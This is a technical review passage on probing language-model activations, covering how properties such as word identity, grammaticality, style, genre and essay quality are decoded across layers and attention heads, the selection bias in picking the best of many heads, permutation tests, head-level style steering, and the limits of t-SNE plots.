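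Li and Subramani also conclude that word identity becomes increasingly non-linear in deeper layers. The evidence for this is weak, because the probe with a hidden layer was only slightly more accurate than the linear one at most depths, and it had just 64 hidden units to distinguish a large number of base forms. Their results from earlier stages of training are more informative. In OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, base-form accuracy was highest at early checkpoints and tended to decline with further training. The number of layers stays the same during training, so depth alone can't explain the decline. They suggest that models replace word identity with representations that predict better, but acknowledge that the number of base forms and the rarity of many of them could explain part of the gap between the two tasks.

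Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a more complicated curve. They studied versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two models built for search and similarity. They used a probe to predict each input token from the activation at its position, by mapping the activation back into the space of input embeddings and picking the best match. Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end.

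The recovery is good evidence that the fall before it was not deletion. In a GPT-type model, the only other positions that a token can draw on are earlier ones, which may allow a guess at the token but have not seen it. Whatever else the probe reads at a late layer must have been at the token's own position all along, in a form that the probe could not read halfway up. (This argument doesn't cover one of the search models, which uses full attention.)

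Rizwan and colleagues also tested how far shared wording, rather than meaning, determines which sentences have similar activations. Each test has a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. For "a red car overtook the bus", the distractor might be "a red bus overtook the car". The model passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Failures occurred at every layer and became less common only in later ones. The search models passed nearly every test in which the distractor named a different entity, but did less well when it changed an attribute or relation. The success rate often dipped in the middle layers with averaged activations, whereas it levelled off or rose slowly in those layers with the last token's activations.

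On a standard set of text-embedding tasks, classification and retrieval scores also dipped in the middle layers. The best scores were usually in the last few layers, though often not in the final one. This is hard to reconcile with *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, which recommends probing at 60% depth, because both studies cover Gemma 3 and use versions of the same benchmark. Until someone runs both procedures on the same tasks, 60% is a reasonable starting point for building a classifier, but not an established fact about which layers represent meaning.

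Unlike word identity and inflection, which are properties of single words, grammaticality depends on how the words in a sentence fit together. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* found a different curve for it, with linear probes generally doing best in the middle layers. The study took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. It then trained the probes on the last token, usually a punctuation mark, in six models that had not been instruction-tuned.

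The evidence suggests that these probes detect more than improbable text, even though they were trained on such crude damage, so they seem to avoid the difficulty with grammar pairs described earlier. Their scores correlated only weakly with the probability the model gave to a sentence. They were better than that probability at identifying ungrammatical sentences in three hand-compiled English test sets, but worse at identifying implausible sentences.

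However, the hump in the middle is only weak evidence of where the signal is. Probes on about 10 activation dimensions chosen from all the layers together still worked well, and probes on randomly chosen dimensions also worked, though less well, which suggests that the signal is spread across most layers. The hump may also be partly due to the token position. Information about the sentence has to reach the full stop before a probe can detect it there, and by the last layers the activation at that position is mostly needed to predict what comes next.

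### Style and genre

In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce StyleVector, a method for making a model write like a particular person. To see where Llama-2-7B-chat encodes a user's style, they collected texts by each user, such as headlines, paper titles and tweets, and had GPT-3.5 respond to the same inputs. At every layer, they trained a logistic probe on the last token to distinguish the user's texts from GPT-3.5's. The AUC, averaged over users, was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth. They conclude that the activations controlling style are typically in the middle to later layers, which agrees with their finding that steering worked best from about layer 15.

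But each probe was trained to separate a user's texts only from texts by GPT-3.5, so a probe that detects machine writing would do well for every user without detecting any user's style. Texts by other users on the same kind of task would make much better negative examples. An easier check is to test whether a probe trained for one user ranks that user's texts above another user's.

The high score in the first few layers is also suspicious. The last token has had little chance to gather information by then, so the probe may be relying on something simple, such as how the text ends. For one user, the tokens closest to the style vector were a colon, "ips", "for", "What" and "Need", which come from headlines such as "Tips for…" and "What Parents Need to Know". This writer does habitually use such headlines, but so do many advice columns.

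In *Layered Insights*, Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) compared human authors using two existing authorship attribution models, but with representations from all the layers instead of only the final one. This greatly improved attribution on texts from outside the models' training domain. They report that different layers specialise in different linguistic aspects. If so, it is a mistake to look for a single "style layer", because vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure could each have their own depth profile. The gain from combining layers is only indirect evidence of specialisation, though, since combining several noisy measurements of the same thing also improves prediction. Kulumba and colleagues found nearly identical probe maps in their fine-tuned authorship models, which is another reason not to infer much from such profiles.

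Genre seems to become easier to decode with depth. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) averaged Mistral-7B's activations over each text and trained several standard classifiers on them. They measured macro F1, which balances missed examples against false alarms in each genre and gives rare genres the same weight as common ones. The best score was 0.98 on paragraphs in five categories (instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code) and 0.71 on web texts in eight categories, including news, opinion and sports reports. Scores rose with depth on both datasets.

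The 0.98 should be discounted somewhat. A chat version of Mistral-7B wrote the paragraphs in response to 669 prompts, GPT-4 divided them up and labelled them, and people then removed the errors. Each prompt produced several paragraphs on one topic. The paper reports an 80/20 split but not whether it kept each prompt's paragraphs together. If it didn't, some test paragraphs came from the same prompts as training paragraphs. The web texts are a more realistic test, and the 0.71 there is well above what guessing among eight classes would give.

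As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues ran the same probes on a Mistral-7B with random weights. The trained model did better, and they argue that the probes therefore rely on true representations rather than spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a trained model also represents topic and layout better than a random one, so a probe that depended on either would pass too. A classifier using word counts would have been a more informative control, particularly for telling code from speech.

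### Essay quality

In the broadest study of essay quality across layers, *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) probed eight language models on two collections of English essays and one of Portuguese essays from the Brazilian exam. Information about quality emerged gradually across the layers and was robust to different ways of prompting. Non-linear probes were only slightly and inconsistently better than linear ones, so the rise is probably not due to linear probes missing information in the early layers.

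The robustness to prompting is a little surprising, given how much Chi and colleagues' essay scores fell when they removed the essay question and the instruction. Rewording a prompt may matter less than leaving it out.

Probes trained on one essay question partly worked on others, even though the marking schemes differed. This is encouraging because vocabulary specific to one question can't explain the transfer, but a probe that relies on essay length could transfer too.

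Zuo and colleagues also identified individual neurons whose activity correlates strongly with essay scores, and these neurons tended to be in deeper layers for longer essays. They interpret this to mean that longer essays rely more on deeper layers. It isn't obvious why they would, since one attention head can draw on 1,000 tokens as directly as on 100. Long and short essays usually answer different questions and often come from students of different ages, and either difference could change which neurons correlate with the score. Comparing long and short answers to the same question would help separate the effect of length from these other differences.

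Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) found a different curve for a related property, the proficiency of language learners, with probes consistently doing best in the middle layers. They trained the probes on activations from three Qwen3 embedding models to predict proficiency on the European scale from beginner to near-native, using texts from nine collections in seven languages. The predictions agreed well with the assigned levels (a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.7) and clearly beat a baseline of surface features. On a collection not used in training, however, scores collapsed for all types of probe and all model sizes.

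That collapse makes the curve ambiguous. The middle layers best predicted levels within a familiar collection, where a probe can use that collection's tasks, topics and marking habits. These layers may be the best for detecting proficiency, or only the best for recognising which tasks beginners did. A curve computed on unseen collections would be lower and noisier, but it would come closer to locating proficiency.

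### Differences in depth that may come from method

| Property | Study | Models | Text unit and token position | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech to coreference | Tenney and colleagues | BERT | Words and phrases, at their own tokens | Gains come earlier for parts of speech, later for coreference |
| Inflection | Li and Subramani | 25 models | Word, at its last token | High and nearly flat |
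| Base form | Li and Subramani | 25 models | Word, at its last token | Falls with depth |
| Token identity | Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two search models | Each token, at its own position | High, lowest mid-depth, partial recovery, late fall |
| Grammaticality | *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality* | Six base models | Sentence, at its last token | Best in the middle |
| User's text or GPT-3.5's | Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | Short text, at its last token | High everywhere, rising |
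| Genre | Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Paragraph or web text, averaged | Rising |
| Learner proficiency | Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan | Three Qwen3 embedding models | Learner's text | Best in the middle |
| Essay score | Zuo and colleagues | Eight models | Essay | Rising |

The table's order of words first, sentences next and whole texts last could result from where each study probed, rather than from the order in which models handle them. The studies of single words probed each word at its own position, where the answer is available from the start. The grammaticality study probed a whole sentence at its final token, which has to receive the information from other tokens. If a researcher probed for the tense of the main verb at both places in the same sentences, the curve would probably be flat at the verb, but at the full stop it would start at chance, like the last-token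 profile in the comma example.

An average over all tokens already includes the whole text's vocabulary at layer 0, so information about words moving between positions can't explain the rise in probe scores that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues found for genre. It could explain the rise that Zhang and colleagues found at the last token. The two curves could therefore have quite different causes even though they have the same shape.

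The shape of the curve also depends on the difficulty of the task. A probe for tense has only a few possible labels, most of them common, while a probe for a word's base form has a great many, most of them rare. Accuracy on an easy task can reach its ceiling in the first layers and then stay flat, even if later layers make the property clearer. Harder test texts could reveal this later improvement, as could a measure such as description length that continues to improve after accuracy levels off.

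The models also differ from study to study. An embedding model such as Qwen3-Embedding is trained to turn a text into a useful vector, whereas Llama's last layers serve to predict the next token. The contrast between the middle peak for learner proficiency and the steady rise for essay scores might therefore come from the models, the texts, or a real difference between proficiency and quality. Running the nine learner collections through one of Zuo and colleagues' eight models, with the same probe and token position as for the essays, would remove differences in model and method from the comparison.

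## Probing single attention heads and choosing the best of many

Whole layers are a coarse unit for locating a property. Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 layers but 1,024 attention heads, and fitting a separate probe to each head gives one score per head instead of one per layer. Researchers could use these scores to locate a property in a few heads. But when they pick the highest of 1,024 scores, it tends to overstate how well that probe performs, even if every probe is sound.

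### A grid of probes for essay scores

Chi and colleagues built grids like this for essay quality. They used the ASAP essays, which answer eight questions, and ASAP++, which adds trait scores for the six questions that lacked them. The model received the question, the essay and an instruction to evaluate the essay from a particular perspective, such as its content. They recorded each head's 128 output values at the last token and fitted a ridge probe with a fixed penalty (λ = 0.01). They trained on seven questions and tested on the eighth, holding out each question in turn. This split is demanding because the probe must generalize to a new question and to the way its raters mark.

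They then reported the head with the highest QWK on the test essays. Averaged over the eight questions, its QWK was 0.652 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.654 for Qwen3-8B, while the best of six earlier systems for scoring unseen questions averaged 0.597. On the overall score, Llama reached 0.698 and the best earlier system reached 0.679. The gap was wider on some traits, such as conventions (0.546 against 0.476).

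Probes on most heads could separate better essays from worse ones to some degree. For some combinations of trait and question, heads in layers 10 to 16 did best, and those in layers 1 to 5 and 21 to 25 did worse. The residual stream can carry earlier layers' results past the heads in layers 21 to 25, so the dip there doesn't show that the model has lost the information about quality. Chi and colleagues also drew t-SNE plots of the 128 numbers, in which essays with high and low scores gather in different regions. The plots agree with the probes, as expected, because both use the same activations.

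They repeated the Llama experiment with parts of the input missing:

| Text given to the model | Average QWK of the best heads |
|---|---|
| Essay question, essay and instruction | 0.652 |
| Essay and instruction | 0.576 |
| Essay question and essay | 0.541 |
| Essay only | 0.527 |

Each of the four rows reports the best of the same 1,024 heads on the same essays, so the selection should inflate them by similar amounts, and the differences between them are fairly trustworthy. But removing the instruction also moves the recording position from the end of the instruction to the end of the essay. Some of the drop may come from this move, and adding a neutral closing line such as "End of essay" would have shown how much.

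### Linear probes, larger probes and "perspectives"

Chi and colleagues also tried a larger probe, an MLP with 256 hidden units. Its average score was lower than the ridge probe's in all three models, for example 0.587 against 0.652 in Llama. They take this as a sign that the model encodes essay traits linearly.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because an MLP can make linear predictions too. Each hidden unit in this one applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For any number z,

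z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z),

so two hidden units are enough to reproduce the ridge probe exactly. If the MLP still does worse on new essays, the fault lies in the fitting. It has about 33,000 parameters to the ridge probe's 128, so it may have overfitted. It may also have learned too little, since it processed 2,048 essays per update. ASAP has about 13,000 essays, which allows only about six updates in each pass through the training data.

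The results by trait look more like overfitting to the training questions. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP nearly matched the ridge probe on content (0.639 against 0.649), which has training scores from seven questions. It did much worse on organisation (0.296 against 0.590), which has training scores from only three. Prompt adherence also has only three training questions, but the gap there was much smaller (0.631 against 0.688), perhaps because all the questions scored for it ask students to respond to a source text and so resemble each other.

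The ridge probes alone are good evidence that a lot of information about essay quality is linearly readable. It would take a well-tuned MLP to show how much more information there is.

Chi and colleagues describe the model as having "evaluation perspectives" on the basis of two further analyses. In the first, they took the eight best heads for one question and trait and applied their probes to every word of an essay. Different heads gave the same word different scores, and they infer that the heads evaluate essays from different perspectives. But they had trained these probes only on the last token, so two probes can agree on almost every essay and still disagree on words in the middle of one. A better test would be whether two heads together predict scores better than either does alone.

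In the second analysis, they computed a direction for each trait and question by summing the differences in average activation between every pair of score levels. For five of the eight questions, the directions for different traits were very similar in all three models, with average cosine similarities above 0.8. The labels alone could produce this similarity, since human scores for different traits often rise and fall together, as Chi and colleagues note. The similarity between questions for the same trait varied more. It was consistently above 0.7 for language and narrativity, but lower or more scattered for some other traits.

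Chi and colleagues conclude that models adapt their perspective to the type of essay, but the essay questions also differ in topic and scoring scale, and any direction estimated from a limited number of essays is noisy. Splitting the essays on one question into random halves and comparing the direction estimated from each half would show how much similarity to expect when the perspective can't have changed.

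### The best of 1,024 heads by chance

If no head carried any information about essay quality, the correlation between a probe's predictions and the human scores would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n on a test of n essays, or 0.1 for 100 essays. If the heads' errors were also independent, the best of 1,024 heads would still reach a correlation of about 0.32 on average, because the highest of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean.

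| Independent probes with no signal | Best correlation, 100 essays | Best correlation, 1,800 essays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 (one for each layer) | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 (one for each head) | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Most ASAP questions have about 1,800 essays, and when the correlation between predicted and human scores is positive, QWK can't exceed it. Chance therefore can't explain QWK values near 0.65, so the heads carry information about essay quality.

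Chance matters much more for the comparison with earlier systems. Suppose every head had a true correlation of 0.60. With 1,800 essays, the measured correlation has a standard deviation of about (1 − 0.6²)/√1,800 = 0.015, so the highest measured correlation among 1,024 independent heads would be about 0.65. This increase would account for the whole gap between the best earlier system and Llama. Averaging over eight questions wouldn't remove the bias, because each of the eight scores is already a maximum over heads.

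The real bias must be smaller, because heads are far from independent. They read from the same residual stream, and researchers test them on the same essays with the same human scores. If a rater gave an essay an odd score, most of the probes will mispredict it. If all 1,024 heads were copies of one head, picking the best would add no bias. If the errors of every pair of heads correlate at 0.5, the expected best correlation with 100 essays falls by a factor of √(1 − 0.5), from 0.32 to about 0.23. However, if neighbouring heads share more of their errors than distant ones, chance can raise the correlations across a whole region of the grid, which looks much more convincing than one isolated head.

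Choosing the head by its results on the test question brings a second advantage that isn't due to chance. Suppose head A truly scores 0.65 on question 1 and 0.50 on question 7, while head B does the reverse. Choosing the better head for each question after seeing the results gives 0.65 on both, while using one head for both gives an average of 0.575. More test essays wouldn't close this gap, because it comes from choosing heads with human scores from the target question, which the earlier systems didn't have.

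Chi and colleagues acknowledge that, because they searched for the best head on the test set, the comparison doesn't imply that their method outperforms the earlier systems. But their introduction lists performance "surpassing existing methods on certain attention heads" among their contributions.

They also find that larger models do better, with averages rising from 0.622 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.654 for Qwen3-8B. Picking the best head gives larger models a slight advantage here too, since Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads to choose from and Qwen3-0.6B has 448.

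### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier. A brain scan measures activity in up to about 100,000 small volumes called voxels, and researchers often pick out the responsive ones for closer study. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it.

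They demonstrated it on scans of people who were looking at pictures of objects. In some runs they judged whether the object was animate, and in others whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the runs to select voxels that responded differently between conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on the odd runs and testing it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

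Replacing the scans with random numbers gave equally good results. The voxels had been selected before the data were split, so the selection favoured voxels whose noise happened to follow the same pattern in both halves. When the voxels were selected using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy in identifying the task also fell to chance, while accuracy in identifying the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant.

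A researcher who ranks all the attention heads on the full set of essays, keeps the top 50 and then cross-validates a probe on those 50 has made the mistake of using the test essays to choose the heads, even if the cross-validation keeps training and test essays apart.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). They did not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may often be small or affect only a side result. The same standard seems fair for head grids. The bias in Chi and colleagues' scores undermines their lead over earlier systems but hardly affects the finding that essay quality can be decoded from single heads.

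### Choosing a head without the test labels

The simplest remedy is to choose the head on validation texts and then score it once on test texts that played no part in the choice. If there is too little data to set aside a validation set, nested cross-validation does the same job. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested it on classifiers whose settings had to be tuned, using data that included random sets with no real difference between the classes. An inner loop makes the choice and an outer loop measures the result. For the ASAP essays it would work like this:

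1. Set aside one essay question.
2. For every head, fit a probe on six of the other seven questions, score it on the seventh, and rotate.
3. Take the head with the best average, refit its probe on all seven questions, and score it once on the question set aside.
4. Repeat with each question set aside in turn.

Each fit in step 2 leaves out two of the eight questions, and there are 28 such pairs, so computing the overall score takes 28 × 1,024 = 28,672 small ridge fits. The procedure also tests how stable the location is. If the best head is the same, or comes from the same few layers, in all eight rounds, the location is fairly stable. If the best head is in a different part of the model each time, the final score is still a fair measure of the method, but not of any particular head.

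In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of layer can matter. They trained probes on last-token activations from six models to predict a passage's relevance to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The data came from 54 queries, and all passages for a query stayed in the same split. In each of five rounds, they chose the layer and the ridge penalty on validation queries, then tested on unseen ones. For comparison, they also reported an "oracle" score, with the layer chosen on the test queries.

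The oracle scores were higher by 0.02 QWK on average. The largest difference was for Llama 3.1 8B (0.359 against 0.322), and there was none for Qwen3-8B. The study also compared the probes with relevance scores generated by the models, using six models and three definitions of relevance. Choosing the layer on test data wouldn't have reversed any of these 18 comparisons. This is reassuring about layer profiles, which involve only a few dozen candidates that are very similar to their neighbours, but chance can inflate the best score more when it is chosen from a grid of 1,024 heads.

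A permutation test shows whether the best head's score is higher than chance would produce among that many heads. The researcher shuffles the human scores among essays on the same question, refits the probes for all the heads, and records only the highest probe score. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of best scores to expect when there is no signal. If the real best score is higher than 99% of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each shuffle applies to all the heads at once, so the test accounts for the correlations between them. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) explains how the same approach accounts for testing every voxel in a brain image.

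The common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each head's p-value by the number of heads. It is often too strict because it ignores the correlation between heads. When Huang and colleagues applied it to layers, the number of models with a significant peak on the shortest writing task fell from 24 to 9 out of 25. With 1,000 shuffles, which are enough for the test on the maximum, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Multiplying it by 1,024 heads gives a value above 1, so no head could pass. The correction would need more than 20,000 shuffles for any head to reach the usual 5% threshold.

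Refitting a whole grid 1,000 times is less work than it sounds. The ridge weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds a head's activations and y the human scores. Only y changes from one shuffle to the next, so the computer has to calculate the rest only once for each head.

Even when the best head passes the permutation test and has real signal, part of its score can be due to luck, so the score may not be accurate. Researchers who want to report how well a head predicts essay scores also need held-out data.

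### Editing the heads that detect style

Some researchers rank heads in order to change them. *Dressing Up LLM* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes DRESS, a method for making a chatbot answer questions in the style of Shakespeare's plays or of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel. DRESS starts from about 4,000 pairs of answers for each style. The answers in a pair have the same meaning, but one is in the target style and the other in ordinary language. One answer in each pair already existed, and GPT-4 wrote the other.

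They trained a probe on every head's last-token output to tell the two styles apart, using four fifths of the data, and ranked the heads by accuracy on the remaining fifth. They kept the top 64 of the 1,600 heads in Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. In each of these heads, they subtracted the ordinary answer's activation from the stylised one's for every pair and found the 16 directions that accounted for most of the differences. While the model writes, DRESS adds a vector along each direction i with strength

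αᵢ = λ(1 + γᵢ)βᵢ.

Here βᵢ is the average difference between the two styles along that direction, and λ sets the overall strength. The factor γᵢ is the cosine between the direction and the vector from the current activation to the average stylised activation, so the steering is stronger where the text has not yet reached the target style.

Ma and colleagues calculated an overall score by multiplying the share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target style, similarity in meaning to the model's normal answer, and fluency. For the Chinese novel, DRESS scored 29.1%, fine-tuning 23.5% and prompting with examples 22.7%. For Shakespeare, DRESS scored 28.9% and the best alternative 26.8%. These scores are based on text that the edited model wrote in answer to new questions, so the high validation accuracies of the chosen heads can't have inflated them.

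The results give less evidence about whether DRESS chose the right heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), also ranked heads by probe accuracy and edited 64 of them, but it scored only 21.8% on the Chinese style. DRESS scored 23.8% without the factor γᵢ, so most of its advantage over ITI on that style came from adjusting the strength of the edits as the model writes. The best evidence for choosing heads at all is that a method that edited six whole layers did worse than ITI on both styles (15.5% on the Chinese one), though the two methods also differ in other ways.

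Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, found that editing attention heads to change a model's style makes its answers less truthful. Their method, StyliTruth, ranks heads by how well a probe detects style, and again by how well it separates true answers from false ones. For heads near the top of both lists, StyliTruth removes the style directions from the truth data before looking for truth directions, so that editing one shouldn't disturb the other.

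Shen and colleagues justify this step by showing that style and truth directions overlap more in the shared heads than elsewhere. They report a t statistic of 2.71 with a p-value of 0.0011, but that t can't give a p-value below about 0.003. The way they chose the heads could also explain some of the overlap. Probes work best in heads where the two groups of texts differ clearly, and the directions estimated in those heads are less noisy. Noise makes directions look unrelated, so a real overlap is easier to see there.

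In the Chinese test, 50.0% of StyliTruth's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 30.6% for DRESS, and StyliTruth also had the better style score. In the English test, the figures were 38.9% and 33.3%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that each test had 72 questions. The English difference would then be 28 answers against 24, which could easily be chance, while the Chinese difference, 36 against 22, is less likely to be.

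### Whether only the best heads carry style

Both papers describe style as present in every layer but concentrated in a subset of heads within each. Shen and colleagues found that heads sensitive to truth were mostly in the middle layers. This makes the even spread of style across layers more credible, since the same method can detect a concentration in particular layers when there is one. But these styles are very easy to detect. The Shakespeare texts keep their original spelling, with words like "haue" and "vnkinde", so a head could help a probe a great deal just by gathering information about unusual tokens.

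Ranking heads always produces a top 64, even if accuracy declines smoothly and the 65th head is almost as good. Shen and colleagues found that results got worse as they edited more heads, which they attribute to including unrelated heads. However, editing more heads also increases the total strength of the edit, which could worsen results even if every head carried style. Editing the heads ranked 65 to 128 instead of the top 64, at the same total strength, would distinguish the two explanations. In DRESS, by contrast, performance stayed stable as the number of heads grew.

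An experiment with very little data suggests that the exact choice of heads may not matter much. Ma and colleagues ran DRESS on the Chinese style with 1% of the training data, about 40 pairs. If they split these as before, the validation set had only about 16 texts, so a head's accuracy could take only about 17 values. Many of the 1,600 heads would then have tied, making the choice of the top 64 partly arbitrary. DRESS still scored 24.7%, better than prompting. The drop from 29.1% could come from poorly chosen heads, less accurate directions or both.

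Probing heads one at a time also misses information spread thinly across many of them. Suppose the best head identifies a style 80% of the time, while 25 other heads are each right only 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of those 25 is right about 85% of the time. A grid would mark the one head as the place where the model encodes style and leave the 25 pale, although together they carry more information about it. Real heads share many of their errors, so the vote would gain less than this, but the grid doesn't show how much less. To find out, a researcher can compare a probe trained on all the heads outside the top 64 with one trained on the top 64 together.

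## Drawing activations with t-SNE

Many probing papers include a plot alongside their scores, with each text shown as a dot coloured by its label. Separate patches of colour suggest that the model distinguishes the labels. An attention head in Llama-2-7B-chat outputs 128 numbers and the residual stream has 4,096, so two coordinates per text can preserve very little. These coordinates are usually chosen with t-SNE, introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008). It is designed to keep near neighbours close together, at the expense of most other distances.

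### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE uses only the activations. The labels play no part until the researcher colours the finished plot.

The first step turns distances into probabilities. Write dᵢⱼ for the distance between the activations of texts i and j. The probability that text i would pick j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum covers every text except i. The width σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance, and each text has its own. The researcher sets the widths indirectly, by choosing one perplexity for the whole plot, typically between 5 and 50. For each text, the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives

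perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

If the probabilities for text i were 1/30 for each of 30 other texts and zero for the rest, H would be log₂ 30 and the perplexity would be 30, so perplexity is a soft count of neighbours. σᵢ is smaller for a text in a crowded region than for an isolated one.

The algorithm then combines the two directions, with n for the number of texts:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

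On the plane, it measures the similarity of two dots at positions yᵢ and yⱼ with a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.

The formula changes because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance apart, but on a plane only three can. The second formula has a heavy tail, so similarity falls slowly with distance. Under a bell curve, exp(−distance²), two dots with a similarity of 0.01 (before dividing by the sum) are 2.1 units apart. Under the heavy-tailed formula, they are 9.9 units apart. Moderately different texts therefore end up far apart, which creates much of the empty space between clusters.

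Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the similarities on the plane are from the original ones:

KL = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Each pair's contribution to the loss is weighted by pᵢⱼ, so separating two near neighbours raises the loss sharply. A pair with pᵢⱼ close to zero adds almost nothing, wherever its dots land. Placing such a pair close together raises the loss only because the qᵢⱼ add up to 1, so increasing one pair's share reduces what is left for the others. The dots usually start at random positions, and the algorithm can settle into many different arrangements that no small move improves.

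### What survives in the plot

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot means almost nothing, because each text has its own width, σᵢ. Texts in a more spread-out cluster get larger widths, so they end up with much the same probabilities as texts in a tighter one. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and the two appeared about the same size.

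Distances between clusters are hardly more reliable. In another test, Wattenberg and colleagues used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this difference well, but lower values made the clusters look equidistant. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed it well. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, simulated 15 types of cell in three broad classes. A default t-SNE plot showed all 15 types, but the positions of the isolated ones depended mostly on the random starting positions of the points.

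t-SNE preserves even near neighbours only partly. In that simulation, 13% of a point's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest on the plot.

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a plot can show well-separated clusters even when the data has hardly any separation.

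Their proof relies on a property of the first formula. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction, and every term in the bottom, by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so that texts in the other cluster are three times as far away. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 109. The other cluster is now only 4% farther away, yet t-SNE produces the same plots. Bergam and colleagues did this to measurements of 2,638 cells. The altered data had much weaker clusters, but its plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original.

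They also proved that no t-SNE plot can show one point extremely far from all the others. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent users in with the rest. An essay unlike all the others may likewise appear inside a cluster.

### A property that the plot hides

Suppose each of a head's 128 outputs has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the averages for formal and informal texts differ by 2 in just one output. As before, a linear probe can then classify 84% of texts correctly.

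t-SNE has to work from distances across all 128 dimensions. In each dimension, the squared difference between two texts of the same class averages 2, for a total of 256. For texts from different classes, the one informative dimension adds 2² = 4, for a total of 260. But squared distances vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 32, so a difference of 4 hardly affects which texts are neighbours. With 500 texts in each class, about six of a text's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own class, when chance alone would give five. The plot would look like a single mixed cloud.

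The 256 has no effect by itself, because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the plot. The plot depends on how large the 4 is relative to the 32. If the averages differed by 6 instead of 2, the difference in squared distance would be 36, and the classes would probably form separate islands. But a linear probe would then be right 99.9% of the time. t-SNE shows a property clearly only when it is among the largest differences between the texts, so a plot without clusters is very weak evidence that a layer doesn't encode the property.

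A few unusual texts can also hide clusters. In the 128-dimension example, a text at the exact average of the collection would be at a squared distance of about 128 from every other text, half the usual 256, and would be the nearest neighbour of almost all of them. Bergam and colleagues added one such point to 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. On embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding about 10% more points of this kind halved a measure of how well the plot separated the five topics.

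Averaging activations might produce central points like these even if no one adds them deliberately. An average over a long text is less noisy than one over a short text, so long texts will tend to lie nearer the centre.

### Clusters with another cause

Suppose 90% of the essays on one question got high marks, but only 10% of the essays on another did. The questions call for different vocabulary, so t-SNE will probably put the two sets of essays in separate clusters. When the researcher colours the dots by mark, one cluster will have mostly high marks and the other mostly low marks, even if the activations contain no information about which essays on the same question are better.

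Length could have a similar effect within a single question and might explain some of the grouping that Chi and colleagues read as "strong discriminative power" in their plots of essay activations.

With some settings, t-SNE can show clusters in data that has none. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 random points in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot showed dramatic clumps. Such clumps wouldn't usually match the labels, but people easily find patterns in a coloured plot, especially if they can keep adjusting it.

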